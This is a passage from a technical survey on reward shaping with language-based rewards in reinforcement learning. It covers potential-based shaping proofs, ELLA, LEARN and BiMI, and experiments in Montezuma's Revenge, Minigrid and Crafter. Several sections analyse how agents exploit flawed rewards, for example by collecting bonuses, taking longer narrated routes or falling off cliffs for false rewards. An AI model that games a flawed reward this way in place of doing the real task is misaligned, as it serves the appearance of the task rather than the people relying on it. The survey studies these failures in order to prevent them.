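LEARN and PixL2R reward the agent for changes in a potential. ELLA gives bonuses for subtasks and subtracts them after a success, while the narration experiments give bonuses that the agent keeps. The form of these rewards determines whether the policy that earns the most reward in training is also the best policy for the task. Ng and colleagues proved that it is when the shaping reward is the change in a potential that depends only on the state. Language scores usually also depend on the agent's past actions, so extending the result to them takes further arguments, some of which have gaps.

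### Why the payments cancel

Ng and colleagues proved that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, for any potential function Φ over states. Their proof uses the equations that define optimal values, but adding up the shaping rewards in one episode shows the same thing more directly.

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, its three shaping rewards are:

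- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is therefore γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), or for an episode of T steps:

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If the task goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(start). The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The best policy therefore stays the best however bad the potential is, even if it gives the most dangerous squares the highest scores.

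The shaping rewards cancel on every trajectory, so they also cancel on average when the outcome depends on chance. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return still falls 0.05 short with shaping, which matters because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

### Adding a count of moves to the state

LEARN's potential depends on the agent's past actions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Two agents on the same ledge can have different potentials because one jumped more on the way there. In their proof, Goyal and colleagues solve this by adding to the game state a count of how often the agent has used each action. Each action's share of the total wouldn't be enough, because a share of 0.5 for "left" could mean one move out of two or fifty out of a hundred, and another move left would change the share by a different amount in each case.

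A joystick move leads to the same places and earns the same task reward whatever the counts are, so an optimal policy for the original game, which ignores the counts, is still optimal in the enlarged version. LEARN's potential is now a function of the state, so the original theorem applies. Goyal and colleagues point out that the enlarged version may also have optimal policies that use the counts. These policies can only use them to choose between actions that are equally good for the task.

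The policy that LEARN trains takes only the state of the game as input, not the counts. The proof shows that this is no disadvantage in principle, because no policy that uses the counts can earn more reward than the best policy that ignores them. The sum above also shows that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that ignore the counts, since the shaping rewards cancel regardless of what the agent observes.

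The proof doesn't show that such an agent will learn equally well. With shaping, the expected return from the ledge is the usual value minus the current potential, which differs between visits. The agent therefore gets different returns after the same screen, and nothing in its input explains the difference. If it learns from complete returns, these differences affect all its actions equally on average and only add noise. PPO usually replaces part of the return with a learned estimate of the state's value, which can't depend on the counts either. Giving the agent the counts as an extra input would remove the problem, much as Toro Icarte and colleagues recommend for reward machines.

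The same argument works for PixL2R if the state includes the video so far. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* proves a general version for episodic tasks, where the potential can depend on any variables but must meet a condition at the end of the episode.

### The final potential must be zero

In an episode that ends, γᵀΦ(end) remains in the return and depends on where and when the agent finishes, and therefore on its actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, each one step away. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, reaching the first adds 100 + 10γ and reaching the second adds 1,000γ, so the second becomes the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.1.

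Those potentials are extreme, but a made-up example with potentials in LEARN's range gives the same result. Two routes lead to a goal with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Route A takes 100 steps, fits the description badly and ends with a potential of −0.5. Route B takes 120 steps, fits the description well and ends with a potential of 0.8. The starting potential is 0. For simplicity, the goal reward and the final potential are both discounted by the length of the route.

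| Reward | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.366 | 0.299 | A |
| With shaping, final potential kept | 0.366 − 0.183 = 0.183 | 0.299 + 0.240 = 0.539 | B |
| With shaping, final potential set to 0 | 0.366 | 0.299 | A |

If the agent keeps the final potential, it does best by taking the longer route, simply because that route fits the description.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(previous state), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. He had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but that still leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the total. The rule also applies when an episode runs out of time. A state where one episode ends can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it.

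The LEARN paper doesn't mention this rule. It gives the same formula for every step, and its proof doesn't cover how episodes end. A program that followed the formula literally would let the agent keep the final potential. With the language weight λ set to 1, as in the example command in the public code, that potential could be worth as much as the goal. If the agent walked left into a skull after 20 steps, ending the episode with a potential of 0.9, it would keep 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.74. Reaching the goal in 100 steps with a final potential of zero would earn about 0.37.

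LEARN's guarantee holds only if the program sets the final potential to zero. The experimental results don't depend on this, because Goyal and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than shaped reward.

### Potentials that change during training

The shaping rewards cancel only if the potential an agent gains on entering a state equals the potential it loses on leaving. The two can differ if the scoring model is still learning while the agent plays. Suppose the ledge has a potential of 0.5 when the agent arrives, and an update raises it to 0.7 before the agent leaves. If the program always uses the latest scores, the agent gains 0.5 and loses 0.7.

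Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the program only has to remember the score from the time of each visit. The shaping reward becomes

γΦ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(current state, time of arrival here)

In the example, the agent loses 0.5 when it leaves the ledge, even if the ledge's score has changed by then. The middle terms cancel again, so the optimal policies stay the same even if the potential never converges. Some researchers had believed that the potential had to converge before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that kept changing at random. Their proof assumes a task that never ends, so episodic tasks still need a potential of zero at the end.

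This result isn't necessary for LEARN, because its network stays fixed while the agent plays and only the counts change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for potentials that depend on the agent's place in a plan. The place changes but the rule for scoring it doesn't, so the potential is fixed once the state includes that place.

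Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN with an unstable potential by adding random noise to its scores in one task. The agent still learned faster than without language, even with a lot of noise. This suggests that LEARN can tolerate random errors, which tend to average out, but the experiment did not test consistent errors, such as a network always misinterpreting "jump" in the same way.

### Can any advice become a potential?

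Many language scores don't start out as potentials. For example, a score may reflect only whether a particular move fits the instruction, which makes it advice about that move. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan et al., 2015) proposed a way to turn any such advice into potential-based shaping.

Their program learns a second set of estimates, Φ(state, action), which predict the total future advice with its sign reversed. When the estimates are accurate, on average

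Φ(now) = −advice + γΦ(next)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(next) − Φ(now) = advice, so the agent receives the original advice as its shaping reward, apparently with a guarantee that the optimal policy won't change.

Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the guarantee. When a potential depends on the action, shaping lowers the value of each action by a different amount, which can change which action looks best. The agent therefore has to add the current value of Φ back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that this correction was unnecessary if Φ started at zero, but Φ moves away from zero as soon as learning starts.

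The failure appeared even in a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and a misleading adviser gave the agent 1 for each move away from it. The agent using the original method never settled on the best policy, and more random exploration didn't help. With the correction, the agent found the best policy. But when the advice was good, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the latest value, which the agent adds back, is lower than the one that produced the reward. The correction therefore discourages the recommended moves.

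Behboudian and colleagues proposed PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the task's values and the advice's values separately and combines them only to choose actions. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero over a set number of episodes, after which the advice no longer affects the agent's choices. PIES found the best policy despite bad advice, and learned faster with good advice on the four-square grid, a larger grid and a pole-balancing task.

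However, the group chose the fade speed based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone using a language model to score an agent wouldn't know in advance which setting to choose. A slow fade eventually removes the influence of bad advice, but the agent could follow that advice for most of its training.

### Why fixed bonuses carry no guarantee

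The narration bonuses don't cancel, so their total depends on the agent's route. Even with a pointer, they can make a longer route more attractive.

For example, suppose an agent can reach a goal with reward 1 in 50 steps by a shortcut or in 100 steps by the narrated route, which also gives bonuses of 0.1 at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut has a discounted return of 0.605. The narrated route has a return of 0.614, with 0.366 from the goal and 0.248 from the bonuses, so the optimal policy takes the narrated route even though it is twice as long.

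Ng and colleagues also proved a converse to their theorem, that an added reward without the potential-based form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Proving that such a reward is safe therefore requires further assumptions about the task. Fixed bonuses aren't always harmful, though. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the layout forces most of the route, so the bonuses probably left the best route unchanged, but reaching that conclusion requires knowing the room.

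Narration can use potentials instead. In one of Ng and colleagues' own experiments, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They added the number of collected flags, n, to the state and used the potential

−t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. This runs from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four, so each flag earns the agent 0.2t, much like a subtask bonus. Here γ is 1 and the final potential is 0, so the shaping rewards for a completed episode always add up to 0.9t. A detour can't increase this total. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on subgoals could cut learning time substantially.

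### ELLA's proof and the role of chance

The appendix to *ELLA* proves that shaping does not change the optimal policies. The proof compares the two ways an episode can end, and it includes the history in the state because the history determines the bonuses the agent has already received.

With or without ELLA's shaping, an agent that still has time to complete the task does best by finishing as soon as possible. If it succeeds, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses it has collected, so collecting more adds nothing. If it fails, it keeps its bonuses, but ELLA limits their size so that they are worth less than success would have been.

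This works if the agent can choose between success and failure. The proof assumes that the task can be solved in a minimum of k steps and that an optimal policy does so. When success depends on chance, a policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and the bonuses from failed attempts count towards its average return.

A made-up task shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose γ is close to 1, the goal is worth 1, and the bonuses total 0.9, which is within ELLA's limit.

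| Policy | Chance of success | Bonuses when it fails | Average return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight for the goal | 50% | none | 0.5 |
| Collects bonuses first | 30% | 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 |

The policy that collects bonuses is worse at the task but earns almost twice as much reward. To keep it from earning more, the bonuses would have to total less than about 0.29, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 is roughly 0.5. If the collecting policy succeeded 49% of the time instead of 30%, the limit would fall to about 0.02. A safe limit therefore depends on how often different policies succeed, which nobody knows before training.

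In BabyAI, the agent's moves always work, but it sees only part of the grid. Near the end of an episode, it may have to choose between searching for the red ball, which it might not find in time, and collecting a bonus by going to a blue box it can already see. The proof doesn't cover that choice, because the agent can't be sure of success even if a short route to the ball exists.

With the settings in ELLA's experiments, the effect on the optimal policy was probably small. Four bonuses of 0.25 are worth at most 1, while completing a task at step 40 is worth about 9.6 after discounting. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, collecting four bonuses in every failed episode adds at most 0.1 to its average return. A drop of about one percentage point in its success rate would cancel that gain.

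Subtracting the bonuses after failures as well would restore the guarantee, because they would then cancel in every episode. Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the bonuses in failed episodes to help the agent early on.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, subtracted the shaping rewards in every episode. They worked with novelty bonuses and similar rewards, and their method in effect waits until the last step and then subtracts all the bonuses the agent has collected. In two grid worlds, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, this kept agents from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training. ELLA's concern may therefore be too pessimistic, although these experiments didn't use language.

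### The best policy can stay the same and still be hard to find

Shaping rewards that cancel over an episode can still help because the agent receives them at different times. When it first moves to a more promising state, its estimate of that move's value rises immediately. The matching deduction may come hundreds of steps later, and the agent needs many episodes to connect it to the move. Until then, the agent tries the promising moves more often.

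An algorithm that learned only from complete episode returns would miss this benefit. In a failed episode with the final potential set to zero, the shaping rewards after any action add up to −Φ(current state), regardless of the action. Shaping therefore helps through the agent's early, inaccurate estimates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a potential needs in order to guide these early estimates. They considered Q-learning, an algorithm similar to Sarsa, with every estimate starting at the same value Q₀. After the agent first tries an action, its estimate for that action rises only if

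task reward + shaping reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

With Q₀ = 0, the combined reward has to be positive for moves that the designer wants to encourage and negative for the others.

This limits the scale of the potential. On the step that reaches the goal, the agent receives the goal reward minus the potential of the previous state. If the goal is worth 1 and the previous potential is 1.5, the agent receives −0.5 and at first learns to avoid the goal. When an episode ends in failure, the agent receives only the negative of the previous potential, so a negative potential gives it a positive reward for failing. For sparse rewards and estimates that start at zero, the potential therefore has to stay between 0 and 1.

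LEARN's potential runs from −1 to +1. If the program followed Grześ's rule, an agent that died with a potential of −0.6 would receive +0.6 on its last step. Over the episode, this would only return what the agent lost when its potential fell, but the agent's first estimates would still favour dying.

Shaping can also penalize small improvements. Because γ is below 1, the shaping reward is slightly negative when a positive potential stays the same. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.005 for the shaping reward to be positive. After 300 moves in LEARN, one more correct move may change the action shares by only 0.002. If the potential rose by the same amount, the shaping reward would be 0.99 × 0.502 − 0.5 = −0.003. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially, which enlarges the differences between states.

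They also tested how much the starting estimates matter. In a 25-by-25 grid, they used the best possible potential, the true value of each square under the optimal policy. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or +1 still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps, while agents that started at zero learned quickly.

A designer can compensate by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final one. This doesn't change which states look better than others, but it shifts the reward on every ordinary step. In another grid experiment, the potential measured the distance to the goal perfectly, and agents trained for 250,000 steps. With a sparse reward, they found the optimal policy only when the constant matched their starting estimates, and they showed no improvement with any other constant tested.

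Even the right constant can cause agents to get stuck. In a version of the grid where every step gives a reward of −1, with γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at zero, the required shift lowers every ordinary potential by 20. The final potential has to stay at zero, so the shift adds 20 to the reward on the last step of every episode, including episodes that run out of time. Some agents kept returning to a square where time had once run out, while others found the goal very quickly. The optimal policy was the same for all of them, and the stuck agents would have found it eventually, but their training was too short.

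Müller and Kudenko (2026) apply several of these lessons in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They show a vision-language model pairs of images and ask which is closer to a goal described in words. They use the answers to train a potential that stays between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and set it to zero in terminal states. Because the potential changes as new answers arrive, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for stored experience after each update.

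To test the effect of wrong answers, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave the correct answer a fixed share of the time. In a simulated door-opening task, agents that received mostly wrong answers tended to start more slowly than agents with only the task reward. But even when every answer was wrong, the agents learned to open the door and eventually did better than those without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading rewards may have made the agents explore more efficiently.

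## What happens when the language reward and the true task diverge?

The wrong judgements in Müller and Kudenko's experiment fed a potential-based reward, so their effects cancelled over each episode. Many language rewards don't cancel, and an agent can go on collecting the wrong ones until training ends. The reward and the task can come apart in four ways:

- The scoring model misreads the words. For instance, it gives a high score for climbing a ladder when the instruction is to stay off it.
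- The model accepts part of an instruction, or the right steps in the wrong order. An agent that should pick up a tool and then fix a machine gets the reward for picking up the tool.
- The instruction is sound but doesn't fit the situation. Directions to a diamond are no help to an agent that a zombie is attacking.
- The instruction itself is wrong. It sends the agent into a room to fetch a flag that isn't there.

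Much of the evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2024 retested two language rewards on longer tasks than the original experiments used.

### Two language rewards in three games

The longest task was all of Montezuma's Revenge, with 97 hand-written instructions. In a Minigrid task, the agent had to move through nine small rooms and touch at least three objects in the right order. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game based on Minecraft, a fixed list of instructions led to mining a diamond.

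Both reward models used CLIP, which the group trained further on expert play from each game. The PixL2R-style model scored only the current frame, while the other, a version of ELLM (Du et al., 2023), scored the changes over several recent frames. Each model converted the images and the instruction into vectors and computed their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Training added this score to the reward at every step. The pointer moved to the next instruction once the scores for the current one totaled 2.0, so an agent that scored 0.5 per step for standing near the right place could use up an instruction in four steps.

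All the agents learned with PPO, for 1 million frames in Minigrid and Crafter and 8 million in Montezuma's Revenge. For comparison, some received a novelty bonus that Huang and colleagues call DEIR.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R-style | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
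| ELLM-style | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PixL2R-style + DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM-style + DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The score combines the success rates *s* of all the subtasks:

score = exp(average of ln(1 + *s*)) − 1

The logarithm keeps an agent from getting a high score by doing a few subtasks very well.

Both language rewards scored below plain PPO in all three games. In Montezuma's Revenge the gap was tiny, and no agent got far. If the group measured success rates in percent, as Crafter does, an agent that always completed three of the 97 instructions and no others would score 0.153. The language rewards cut plain PPO's score by much more in the other two games, by 22% and 50% in Minigrid and by 36% and 44% in Crafter. Adding DEIR to them helped, but the combination did as well as DEIR alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

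It isn't entirely clear which novelty bonus this was. Huang and colleagues cite the paper that introduced a different bonus, NovelD, and list RND in their settings for Montezuma's Revenge. All three are novelty bonuses, so the comparison still shows how an agent performs with a bonus that doesn't use language.

### Misread words

Huang and colleagues tested the reward models directly by taking recordings that matched their instructions and changing one or the other so that they no longer matched. They played the frames backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two tasks together, then swapped their order or cut one in either the recording or the text. A reliable model would give these pairs low scores. The CLIP-based models still gave them high scores, even though Huang and colleagues had used similar mismatched pairs as negative examples in training.

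Real advice contains negation. An earlier study of the same problem, *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023), collected walkthroughs from game forums. One tip for a room in Montezuma's Revenge begins "Don't try to run past the next set of laser gates". A model that ignores "don't" would reward the agent for running at them. LEARN's poor grounding of "jump" in task 14 was a milder error, since it slowed learning without rewarding the opposite of the instruction.

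During training in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected language rewards across large parts of the room, including rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the models also missed many real completions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the game's abstract shapes, which look nothing like the images CLIP originally learned from.

Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal these errors. On test data, 98% of the matches accepted by the Crafter models were real, compared with 83% to 88% in Montezuma's Revenge and 70% to 73% in Minigrid. But the tests used expert recordings, which contain little of what a beginner does. Beginners also complete instructions much less often, so even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the detections wrong.

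### Credit for part of the job

Cosine similarity can also reward unfinished work, because a recording of an agent completing half an instruction still resembles the whole instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents concentrated on the easiest behaviour that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected well-timed jumps.

A trained model makes several kinds of mistake at once. To separate them, Huang and colleagues (2023) replaced the model with programs that compared the agent's actions and states with a list of targets. One program rewarded only complete instructions in the right order. Another also gave half the reward for a partial match. The most lenient one also ignored the order, so the agent could collect the reward for the last instruction first. They ran each agent ten times in each of three rooms.

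The learning-curve score in the table is higher when an agent succeeds earlier and more often. RND is the novelty bonus.

| Training reward | Learning-curve score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | – | 0% |
| Accurate language reward (first room only) | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND + accurate language reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND + partial credit | 0.183 | 73.3% |
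| RND + partial credit in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| RND + trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

PPO went from never reaching the goal to reaching it in every run with an accurate language reward. This points to the reward models as the main cause of the failures, since rewarding completed instructions works when the rewards are correct. However, the result comes from only the first room, where PPO with RND and no language scored 0.633, more than twice as much as PPO with the accurate language reward.

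When the language reward ignored the order of the instructions, agents in the first room kept walking left to the door, which is the last instruction. The door needs a key, so they never got out, even with RND. Agents with the trained model did about as badly. Even at that model's best setting, about a third of the clips it accepted were false positives.

Partial credit did less harm in the room with the laser gates. The average score there was 0.225, compared with 0.201 for RND alone, but half the runs with partial credit never reached the goal. An average can therefore hide the main risk, that some agents get permanently stuck while others learn quickly.

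Huang and colleagues repeat most of these numbers in the 2024 paper but describe the partial-credit program differently. In that description, the program gives a small reward anywhere within a set distance of the target, so an agent that falls off a cliff near the target may receive the reward. Both rules produce false positive rewards, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the group used.

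### Good instructions in the wrong situation

The Crafter reward models had higher precision on test data than those for the other two games, yet every agent that used them scored below plain PPO. Misread instructions therefore probably don't fully explain the low scores, and Huang and colleagues also blame the instructions themselves. A Crafter player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and fight off monsters. The instructions covered the route to the diamond but not what to do when a zombie attacks. During an attack, even a perfectly accurate reward model would reward the agent for continuing towards the diamond and not for defending itself.

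Crafter's scoring may also explain part of the gap. It counts a broad range of achievements, many of which aren't steps toward a diamond. An agent that followed the list faithfully would neglect those and score lower.

Correct instructions can also be too narrow when the room never changes. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the instructions lead down a ladder and along a conveyor belt to the rope. Agents trained with RND alone learned to jump straight to the rope. Adding the accurate language reward, which encouraged the longer route, lowered their score from 0.633 to 0.571, a statistically significant loss.

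In the room with the laser gates, by contrast, the advice was to wait for a gate to switch off before running past, and an accurate language reward raised the score from 0.201 to 0.433. In the third room, it made almost no difference. This suggests that instructions help most when they describe behavior that exploration is slow to discover, such as waiting, and hinder the agent when they rule out a better route.

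### Wrong and incomplete instructions

Testing the effect of a wrong instruction requires knowing exactly what is wrong with it. In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) used a maze where an agent collects flags and takes them to an exit, earning 100 points for each flag. They gave the agent plans that included nonexistent flags. The plans were written in a formal planning language, so the agent could not misread the words.

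The potential was the number of the plan step that the agent had reached, multiplied by a constant. In one of their examples, the only real flag is in room A, but the plan first sends the agent through a hall into room C for another flag:

| Step | Where the agent should be | Flags it should have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hall A | none |
| 1 | Hall B | none |
| 2 | Room C | none |
| 3 | Room C | C |
| 4–6 | Back through the halls to room A | C |
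| 7–9 | Room A, then out through room D | C and A |

An agent that enters room C reaches step 2 of the plan but cannot advance further, because the room has no flag. If it goes back into hall B, it returns to step 1 and loses potential. Every later step requires flag C, so this one early error removes the guidance from all of them, and the agent gets no shaping reward for collecting the real flag in room A.

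The program set the final potential to zero, so shaping left the optimal policy unchanged. But agents whose plans included one, two or three imaginary flags still performed worse than agents with a correct plan throughout 50,000 episodes. The curves barely changed after about 5,000 episodes, so more training didn't seem to be correcting the problem.

Efthymiadis and colleagues then let the agent revise its plan. The program tracked how often the agent found each flag. If the ratio of successes to failures fell below 0.3, the agent searched the whole room, and if the flag wasn't there, the program deleted it and made a new plan. Within a few hundred episodes, these agents did as well as agents with a correct plan from the start. The search relied on a simulator that could return the agent to earlier states. It also relied on a plan made of separate facts that the agent could check, and a neural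 network's score for a sentence doesn't include such facts.

Language models now often write the plans, and they make mistakes too. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that models given short planning problems tended to produce incomplete plans that never reached the goal. Shaping based on those plans didn't help the agents.

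When Huang and colleagues shortened correct instructions in their 2023 study, leaving out some of the intermediate steps had no statistically significant effect on learning, but leaving out all the actions and keeping only the places made learning slower and less consistent. An agent can find its own way between two nearby waypoints, much as ELLA's agents learned to carry and put down a ball without a bonus for either. An agent given only the places had to work out how to make every move.

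### Is a false reward worse than a missed one?

Huang and colleagues argue that false positive rewards do more harm than false negatives, which are correct actions that earn no reward. To test this, they deliberately added errors to a version of the PixL2R-style reward that had access to the right answers. To create false negatives, they removed a percentage of the subgoal rewards. To create false positives, they kept every subgoal reward but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations. The false positives lowered the final score more.

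The two percentages aren't equivalent, however. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 each. A 10% false negative rate removes one subgoal reward, worth 1. A 10% false positive rate adds small rewards at 100 locations, worth 10 in total, as much as all the real subgoals combined. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do serious damage, but not that one false reward is worse than one missed reward.

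In the experiment with partial credit, an agent that used RND and received no language rewards scored 0.550, while one that received accurate rewards plus partial credit scored 0.183. A designer who can't prevent false positives may therefore do better to drop the language reward, at least when a good novelty bonus is available. Similarly, in ELLA's experiments, agents learned worse with a poor termination classifier than with no bonuses.

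Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. It builds on a method by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, which gives the agent a guess *h* at the value of each state, meaning the return it could still earn from there with the best policy. The method adds the guess to the reward and makes the agent look less far ahead:

- new reward = task reward + (1 − λ)γ*h*(next state)
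- new discount factor = λγ

With λ = 1, the agent faces the original task. With a smaller λ, it relies more on the guess, which speeds up learning but can lead it to a worse policy. Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. The limit has two parts:

- how far the guesses fall short of the true values along the best policy's route
- how far the guesses exceed the best values possible in the changed task, along the agent's own route

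Underestimates of the reward matter only along the best route, and if no estimate is negative, the error can't exceed the true value. Overestimates matter wherever the agent goes, and it tends to go where the estimates are high. It can then collect more false rewards, which draw it further from the best route.

Suppose the key is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. An agent that has failed a jump is 100 steps from the key, so its state is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the reward model mistakenly classifies the jump as complete, the agent appears to be 20 steps away, in a state worth about 0.82. The agent still has to go back and make the jump, but the reward encourages it to stay where it is.

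This explanation is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish that false positives are worse. It assumes that specific states mark the completion of each instruction and that language scores can be used as value estimates. The appendix's formula for converting scores to estimates multiplies the true value by a number between 0 and 1, so as written it can never produce an overestimate. The proof also shows that the limit loses a useful guarantee when value estimates are too high, but not that learning becomes slower.

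Missed rewards can break the same guarantee. The guarantee requires that the guess for a state never exceed what the agent could get by taking one step and relying on the guess for the next state. Suppose the model correctly guesses 0.9 for the ledge but misses the only state that follows and assigns it 0. One step from the ledge then appears to be worth 0.99 × 0 = 0, less than 0.9, so the guarantee fails even though no guess is above the true value.

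Cheng and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to every guess makes no difference in their method, so guesses that are uniformly too high are harmless. The danger comes from guesses that are too high in particular wrong places, such as the air beside a cliff.

False positives don't always ruin training. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents learned only from a vision-language model's reward, in a simulated house and on tasks such as opening an Android app. The reward was sometimes wrong, but agents that earned more of it also did better at the real task. For as long as they trained the agents, the researchers never saw the true reward fall while the model's reward kept rising. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose unusually long and difficult tasks, which may exaggerate the effect of false rewards.

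### BiMI: fewer and smaller rewards

Huang and colleagues designed a replacement called BiMI (binary mutual information), which makes two changes. The first is to pay once, when the score passes a strict threshold, instead of paying a little at every step. The pointer then moves to the next instruction. They set the threshold using recordings that really do match their instructions, with the aim of accepting at least 90% of them. (The printed pseudocode instead uses the 90th percentile of those scores, which would reject most real matches. The reported detection rates of 95% or more fit the description in the text.)

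BiMI also reduces the reward for any instruction that the model detects suspiciously often:

reward = max(1 − *p*, 0) if the score passes the threshold, otherwise 0

Here *p* is the share of time steps in the previous training round on which the score for that instruction passed the threshold. If the model detected "climb down the ladder" on 30% of those steps and "jump to grab the key" on 2%, the next detection earns a reward of 0.7 for the ladder instruction and 0.98 for the key instruction.

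The subtraction is the same for true and false detections, so both earn 0.7 for the ladder. A false detection also still moves the pointer too early. BiMI therefore limits how much reward an agent can earn from false detections but doesn't correct them.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
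| PixL2R-style, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| PixL2R-style, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| PixL2R-style, BiMI + DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-style, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-style, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM-style, BiMI + DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, BiMI raised the PixL2R-style agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5, and with it both language rewards beat plain PPO. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI helped only slightly on its own, probably because it leaves long stretches without reward. When DEIR filled those stretches, the scores rose to 0.267 and 0.279, more than 50% above DEIR alone. The agents also picked up the first key more often and received very little reward for falling off cliffs.

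Huang and colleagues report BiMI's gains mainly over the unmodified language rewards, which makes it look more useful than a comparison with DEIR does. In Minigrid, adding the PixL2R-style BiMI reward to DEIR raised the score from 55.5 to 57.7, and adding the ELLM-style version raised it to 56.2. The runs varied so widely that these differences are weak evidence of an improvement. Montezuma's Revenge is the only game where language clearly improved on the novelty bonus.

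In Crafter, subtracting *p* hurt performance. A player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, but BiMI treats frequent detections as a sign of error, so it reduced the reward for drinking. The threshold alone brought small gains, but every language agent still scored well below plain PPO. The instructions also didn't mention zombies, and a stricter reward model can't correct that omission.

### Newer ways to limit the damage

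*VLAW* (2026) also applies a stricter threshold, in this case to robot training. It used a vision-language model to judge whether recordings showed a successful attempt, but the model's yes-or-no answers too often counted failures as successes. The researchers then accepted a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled recordings.

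Another approach is to correct for a judge's known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies it to a vision-based model that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. For a verdict of 1 or 0, one standard correction is

corrected reward = (verdict − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

where *f* is the chance of accepting a failure and *m* the chance of missing a success. With *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, a "yes" is worth 1.29 and a "no" is worth −0.14. Failures then earn 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or zero on average, and successes earn 1.

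Correcting for a reward model's false positive rate works if every failure is equally likely to be rewarded by mistake. But if the model consistently rewards falling off cliffs, an agent can learn to keep doing it. The model's false positive rate then rises during training, and a correction based on the old rate becomes too small.

Reward errors that amount to a change in potential need no correction because they don't change the optimal policy. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) use this policy invariance to exclude such errors and train agents only against the rest.

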